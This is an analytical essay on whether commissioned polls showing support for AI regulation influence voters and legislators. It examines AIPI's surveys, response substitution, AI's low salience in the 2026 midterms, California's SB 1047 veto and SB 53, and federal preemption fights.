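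AI's low salience is awkward for groups such as AIPI, which poll heavily on catastrophic risk. AIPI conceded the low salience at its launch in 2023. A voter may agree that AI could be catastrophic and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. Perhaps such voters don't expect the catastrophe soon, doubt that their member of Congress could prevent it, or gave the pollster an answer they don't fully believe.

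### Asking voters whether a policy would change their vote

Poll sponsors who want to show that AI regulation could affect elections often ask voters directly whether it would change their vote. In AIPI's July 2024 poll on SB 1047, 38% of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a legislator who backed the bill, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. Taken literally, these answers imply that a legislator could gain a lot of support by backing a single bill.

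There is good evidence against taking it literally. Graham and Coppock (2021) studied questions of this type in *Asking About Attitude Change* and found nearly 200 of them in American polls from 2017 and 2018. One of their examples comes from Public Policy Polling, which later surveyed Jay Obernolte's California district for the Tech Oversight Project.

It is hard for voters to say whether a fact makes them more or less likely to support a candidate, because they have to compare how they feel knowing the fact with how they would feel without knowing it. Many people instead report what they think of the candidate or the policy, which Graham and Coppock call *response substitution*. In Alabama in 2017, 29% of voters told a pollster that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more likely to support him. The most likely explanation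 is that they supported him anyway and wanted to say so.

Graham and Coppock checked such answers by running experiments in which a randomly chosen group read a piece of information and another group did not. The difference in attitudes between the two groups gives the information's true average effect. One experiment concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, the accusation lowered Republicans' ratings of him by two points on a seven-point scale but had almost no effect on Democrats, who already disliked him.

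Across ten pieces of information and two parties, answers to the direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 cases. Some of the true effects were close to zero, where the sign is partly luck, but random guessing would have done about as well. In an alternative format, people first gave their opinion and then imagined what it would have been without the information, or with it if they had not yet seen it. Their answers gave the wrong direction in only three cases, all with effects too close to zero to determine the direction.

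AIPI's figures look like response substitution. In the same poll 59% supported SB 1047 and 20% opposed it, so the 38% and 16% could be the more committed members of each side restating their view of the bill. A Democrat who likes the bill could answer "more likely" even if she would vote for her Democratic legislator whatever he did. The Obernolte poll has the same problem. Catastrophic AI risk had a smaller stated effect there than chatbots or data centres, but that ranking may only reflect which of the three proposals people disliked most.

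AIPI has also tested quotations from politicians, and the results should be read with the same caution. A good score shows that people agree with the quotation or like the politician, but not that hearing it would win their votes.

A better test would be an experiment in which the pollster describes the same two candidates to everyone, including their parties and their positions on prices and healthcare, and tells a random half that one of them also supports safety testing for AI. The difference in that candidate's vote share between the two halves would estimate the effect of the position. Even this would probably overstate the issue's effect on real votes, because everyone in the half told about the position would know it, unlike most real voters.

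### The November 2026 election

AI ranked well behind voters' main concerns in surveys before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked far ahead of AI. It also cited a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

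Exit polls at first seemed to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and Reason cites a similar finding from NBC's exit polls. The networks have traditionally shared exit-poll interviews, so these reports may not be independent. Reason took the result as proof that this had been "the data center election".

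A majority of voters can call data centres a major factor while 3% call them the top issue, because a voter can have any number of major factors. The exit-poll result is closer to Fox's urgency rating than to The Argument's top two. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that CBS News itself noted that data centres were not the most crucial issue, and that NBC's exit polls found voters most concerned with economics.

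Republican voters provide the clearest evidence of how much opposition to data centres affected votes. Most of them told CBS News that they opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Opponents of data centres mostly voted for Democrats, and CBS News (2026) reported that in Ohio they backed Sherrod Brown, who won his Senate race. But Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad. These groups overlap, so an exit poll can't easily separate the effect of data centres from the other reasons voters turned against the Republicans.

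NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that Climate Power, an environmental group, had publicised a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. That advantage does not show that the issue won Democrats votes. Voters in NBC's exit polls preferred Democrats on almost every issue, so a lead on this one would be expected in a good Democratic year.

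Reason counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, mostly bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and the side opposed to data centres won all but two. These results are hard to dismiss because they are real votes, but they don't show how much voters care about data centres compared with other issues. Voters decide each measure on its own, without having to weigh it against party or the economy, so their opinion on data centres directly determines the result. In a congressional race, that opinion competes with every other reason to prefer one candidate.

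Less encouragingly for campaigners, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run these advertisements, in which case the advertisements didn't cause the poor results. But before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

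### Can advocates raise AI's salience?

Before the election, Feiner interviewed Alec Tyson, the lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, for *AI backlash is coming for elections* (The Verge, April 2026). Ipsos had found that more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI, but Tyson said that AI and data centres were not near the top of the list when the firm simply asked people what was on their minds. He thought there was room for only a few national issues at a time and that a new one had to be "pretty acute or powerful" to displace the economy or immigration, though he added "at least not yet".

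Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied in the same article that pollsters kept telling him they had never seen an issue rise faster. He had an interest in saying so because he is also part of Public First Action, whose affiliated political committees support candidates who favour AI safeguards. But Navigator's later figures support his point about speed, and they also support Tyson's view, since AI was still 40 points behind inflation in October.

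Carson also argued that voters who don't mention AI spontaneously find it very salient once someone connects it to prices or jobs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a pollster who introduces AI and then asks about it gets the same inflated concern as Fox did. Campaigns also introduce subjects, and unlike surveys they can repeat them for months. But the concern has to last until polling day, and the results for Democrats who advertised on data centres give little reason for confidence that it will.

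Data centres show that a concrete harm can move people. Reason says they were practically a non-issue in 2025, and that voters' main worry is their effect on electricity prices. This only partly helps advocates of safety testing, because a legislator can satisfy people who are angry about their electricity bills by restricting where companies build data centres, without voting for any rule about what AI systems may do.

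Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Feiner in April that job losses could become voters' main worry about AI as soon as that summer. By October they had not clearly done so. When Navigator Research asked people for their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% chose economic harms, including job losses, and 35% chose harms to society, such as fake content. The safety option combined cyberattacks and scams with dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so the poll doesn't show how many people chose it because of the risks AIPI emphasises rather than fraud.

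Carson also conceded that candidates often don't differ clearly on AI. If two candidates agree on the issue, it can't decide a vote between them, however strongly the voter feels. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, found that 55% of the politicians publicly opposing large data center projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Such broad agreement between the parties helps a bill to pass but makes it harder for voters to punish anyone over the issue.

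Jain expects events to matter more than messages, and he compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. In The Argument's survey, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain considers the most exposed to AI. That fits the idea that people demand action once a harm seems immediate. However, factory workers were losing jobs to machines long before AI, which may better explain the exception for manufacturing.

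## Do these polls change what legislators do?

AIPI's strategy is based on the assumptions that legislators underestimate how many voters want AI regulated and that they will act differently once they learn the real figure. Research on other issues supports the first assumption fairly well, but findings on the second are mixed.

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, compared 3,765 state politicians' estimates of their constituents' opinions on nine issues with the constituents' actual opinions. In 2012 and 2014, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Regulating an industry is usually a liberal cause in American politics, so legislators may well underestimate support for regulating AI. This is a guess, because the surveys predate almost all AI legislation.

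The political scientist Alexander Furnas, a guest on a podcast from the Niskanen Center think tank, found a different bias among government officials, lobbyists and media figures, who overestimate how much the public agrees with them. A legislative aide who dislikes AI regulation may therefore suppose that voters dislike it too. But correcting this mistake may not achieve much. Adam Thal, the other guest, found that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial difficulties, and that correcting the error did not change their opinions. Legislators can keep their opinions and still vote with their districts, so experiments that measure votes are more useful.

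### Two attempts to inform legislators

The best evidence for AIPI's theory comes from New Mexico. In the summer of 2008 the governor called a special session of the legislature to consider his spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because they were chosen at random, the information is the likely cause of the difference.

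The New Mexico House has 70 districts, so the survey averaged about 150 respondents in each, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points before any weighting. AIPI's samples in U.S. House districts were larger. If New Mexico legislators responded to results from samples of about 150, imprecision probably wouldn't stop a member of Congress from using AIPI's district figures.

Other differences matter more. New Mexico's legislators receive no salary and have few staff, whereas members of Congress can pay for their own polls. The governor's proposals were new, so legislators had had little time to learn what voters thought. The figures also came from two academics who, unlike an advocacy group, had no stake in the outcome.

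Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, had much less success. In two experiments, they invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, built from a large 2016 election survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions than before. The experiments showed that few legislators were interested in the dashboard, but with so few opening it, they could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

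The two studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a few relevant numbers shortly before a vote and measured how they voted. Kalla and Porter asked legislators to look up information about many issues, with no particular decision in view, and measured their knowledge. An AIPI press release with a long set of crosstabs is more like Kalla and Porter's dashboard. A lobbyist bringing a single page on the member's own district a week before the vote is closer to Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico experiment.

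### How often the majority gets its way

Even a legislator who knows what voters want may not act on it. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state and compared it with state law. Policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Opinion did have an effect, because a state was more likely to have a policy if more of its residents supported it, but a bare majority was often not enough. Policy matched opinion better on more salient issues. This is discouraging for AI regulation, which had very high support but very low salience until the autumn of 2026.

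Matsusaka (2025) reports a somewhat higher figure for individual legislators, who voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. Votes can match opinion more often than laws do because many popular bills never reach a vote, and others pass but fail at a later stage, as California's SB 1047 did.

### SB 1047: passed, then vetoed

The first big vote on SB 1047 came too early for the polls to have influenced it. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May 2024, with seven abstentions according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research was then still interviewing voters for the earliest of the polls compared above. By the time the Senate voted on the final text, on 29 August, supporters had months of favourable polling to show. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's record of votes, gives the August result as 30–9, while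 the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, reported 29–9. The bill therefore received two or three fewer votes than in May, and eight more senators voted against it.

There is no sign in the vote counts that the polls won anyone over, though support might have fallen further without them. The industry spent the summer campaigning against the bill, and KQED reported that three Democrats in Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area had joined in: Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

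The bill had other things in its favour. Democrats controlled both houses, Wiener chaired the Senate's budget committee, and two of the world's most cited AI researchers supported him. In June, before AIPI had polled on the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered a strongly favourable staff analysis. The analysis opened with a public letter from current and former OpenAI employees about the technology's dangers, and argued that the required risk assessments were close to what companies already claimed to do. The committee's amendments made the bill stricter by requiring outside audits from 2028.

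In August Wiener weakened the bill by dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. The division had been the least popular provision in AIPI's July poll, but Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom, at a time when the state had a large budget deficit. Meanwhile, AIPI was publicising a poll under the headline that Californians supported the "strong version".

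The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, six votes short of the 54 needed to override a veto. AIPI's poll with Dean Ball came in mid-September, when Governor Newsom was the only official left to persuade.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He did not mention polls or public support in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was that the bill regulated models according to how much they cost to train instead of how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also pointed out that California was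 home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that safety protocols "must be adopted", which is more or less what voters had told pollsters they wanted. Most respondents had supported safety testing for powerful models, but few can have had a view on whether the law should define those models by training cost, and no pollster could have got a meaningful answer to that question. So Newsom could agree with the majority on the goal and still veto the bill. The industry had lobbied hard, and his stated reasons may not have been his only ones, but supporters could find little in the polls to rebut them.

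Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, still appealed to public opinion in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), published on the day of the veto. It had no visible effect on Newsom, who appointed a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most advanced models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), that group's work came between the veto and SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener that passed the Senate 37–0. Newsom signed it in September 2025. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom had asked for an approach based on expert evidence and got one, which explains his signature without the polls, though public support may have made it awkward for him to do nothing for a second year.

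### Preemption: a popular result with many causes

In Congress, the outcome matched the polls, at least at first. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A poll that Common Sense Media commissioned from Echelon Insights found that 59% of voters opposed such a moratorium, and the Institute for Family Studies' surveys with YouGov also found more opposition than support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

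Senators faced many pressures besides public opinion to remove the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general had objected to it, and so had 17 Republican governors, whose states' own laws were at risk. Child-safety groups and musicians campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, but abandoned it the day before the vote. Without her support the moratorium was probably lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many of the 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of what senators thought of the policy or the polls.

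*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for a bar on enforcing state AI laws. If the polls had persuaded the party's leaders in July that preemption was politically dangerous, the effect lasted less than five months. That attempt failed too, and in December President Donald Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the president can issue one without the votes of senators who might be worried about polls.

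In 2026 preemption gained a Democratic sponsor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the two members of Congress whose constituents the Tech Oversight Project had just polled. Neither legislator withdrew. They could not reasonably be expected to abandon months of negotiation within days, but the pressure was about as direct as polling can apply, since it showed majorities in their own districts opposing a named bill. The draft would bar state laws for three years instead of ten, which may be a response to public opposition or just a concession to win Democratic votes.

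*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that by September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but warned that legislation might not come quickly. Public support for regulation had hardly moved during the year, while AI's salience had risen quickly. If public opinion was behind the change in Congress, rising salience probably explains it better than the large majorities that AIPI had been reporting since 2023.

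### One direct trace

The most convincing sign of influence would be a legislator, a committee or the governor citing a commissioned poll as a reason for a decision. Across the two cases, the only direct evidence is one press release. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener's office wrote that public polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047. The office did not name a pollster, but it added that tech workers supported the bill even more than the general public did, which matches AIPI's July release. It also quoted Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which had paid for the first poll, as saying that the "vast majority of Californians" supported the bill.

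There may be other examples, most likely in floor debates, federal hearings and letters between offices. Legislators also use polls in private conversations that leave no record. In this example, Wiener didn't need a poll to convince him of the bill, because he wrote it. He cited the polls after the legislature's final vote, when he needed to put pressure on Newsom.

Even many citations would be weak evidence, because politicians like to quote polls that agree with what they already plan to do. AIPI's strategy depends on polls changing how legislators vote, which it could test more directly by copying Butler and Nickerson's experiment. It would choose a state legislature with an AI bill coming up, poll every district, send the results to a random half of the members, and compare the two groups' votes. This would cost more than a national survey.

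### Cover and counter-polling

The case for commissioned polls is stronger if they are meant to help legislators who are already sympathetic. Someone like Wiener, or a Republican senator who wants to defy the White House over preemption, has to reassure nervous colleagues that voters won't punish them. A poll is useful for that even if it changes nobody's mind about AI. It also gives a legislator an answer when a company warns that the public doesn't support a bill.

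Polls are also useful for countering an opponent's poll. If supporters of SB 1047 had commissioned no polls, the Bold Decision poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted would have been the only one available, and an undecided member of the Assembly could have taken it as a fair measure of public opinion. AIPI's polls made it much harder to read the Chamber's poll that way. The Chamber's use of the poll also suggests that experienced lobbyists think polls matter in the last days before a vote, although they could be wrong or simply using every tool they have.

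This kind of influence is hard to detect because it mainly prevents events such as a supporter switching sides or a misleading number going unanswered. It is still plausible, and it doesn't require legislators to be as ignorant of public opinion as AIPI's original theory suggests.

### Money when few voters are watching

However, legislators have good reason to discount an advocate's poll, because they know that the sponsor chose the questions and would probably not have published an unfavorable result. They may also discount the voters' opinions. Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes found in *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree* (2016) that state and local politicians assumed constituents who disagreed with them were less informed about the issue. That assumption is often correct for AI bills, which makes polls about these bills especially easy to dismiss.

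Lobbyists can also shape what legislators believe about voters. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had a less accurate picture of what constituents wanted. Staff in such an office have to weigh a poll against what they hear from people they talk to every week.

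Campaign donors get meetings with congressional officials more easily. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman showed this in an experiment with 191 congressional offices, published as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked each office to meet with some of the group's local members. All of these members were donors, but the group told only a random selection of the offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but it is a chance to make a case, and AIPI hopes its polls will earn it that chance.

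The AI industry now puts a great deal of money into elections. Its main political committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, weeks after the Senate defeated the moratorium, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. That is about 76 times what AIPI received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, but that was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised.

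Unlike a poll on safety tests, campaign money can also influence legislators when voters don't care about AI. A committee that wants to punish a legislator for supporting the tests can pay for advertisements about crime or taxes. The legislator then loses votes over issues that voters do care about, and other members notice.

Still, money didn't decide everything. The industry lost in both houses of the California legislature in 2024 and again in the US Senate in 2025. It did better when defending existing law, because opponents of a bill need to stop it only once, in a committee, in either house or on the governor's desk, while its supporters have to win at every stage. The industry had that advantage on SB 1047, and its critics had it on the moratorium. Both measures failed, SB 1047 despite public support in polls and the moratorium in line with public opposition.
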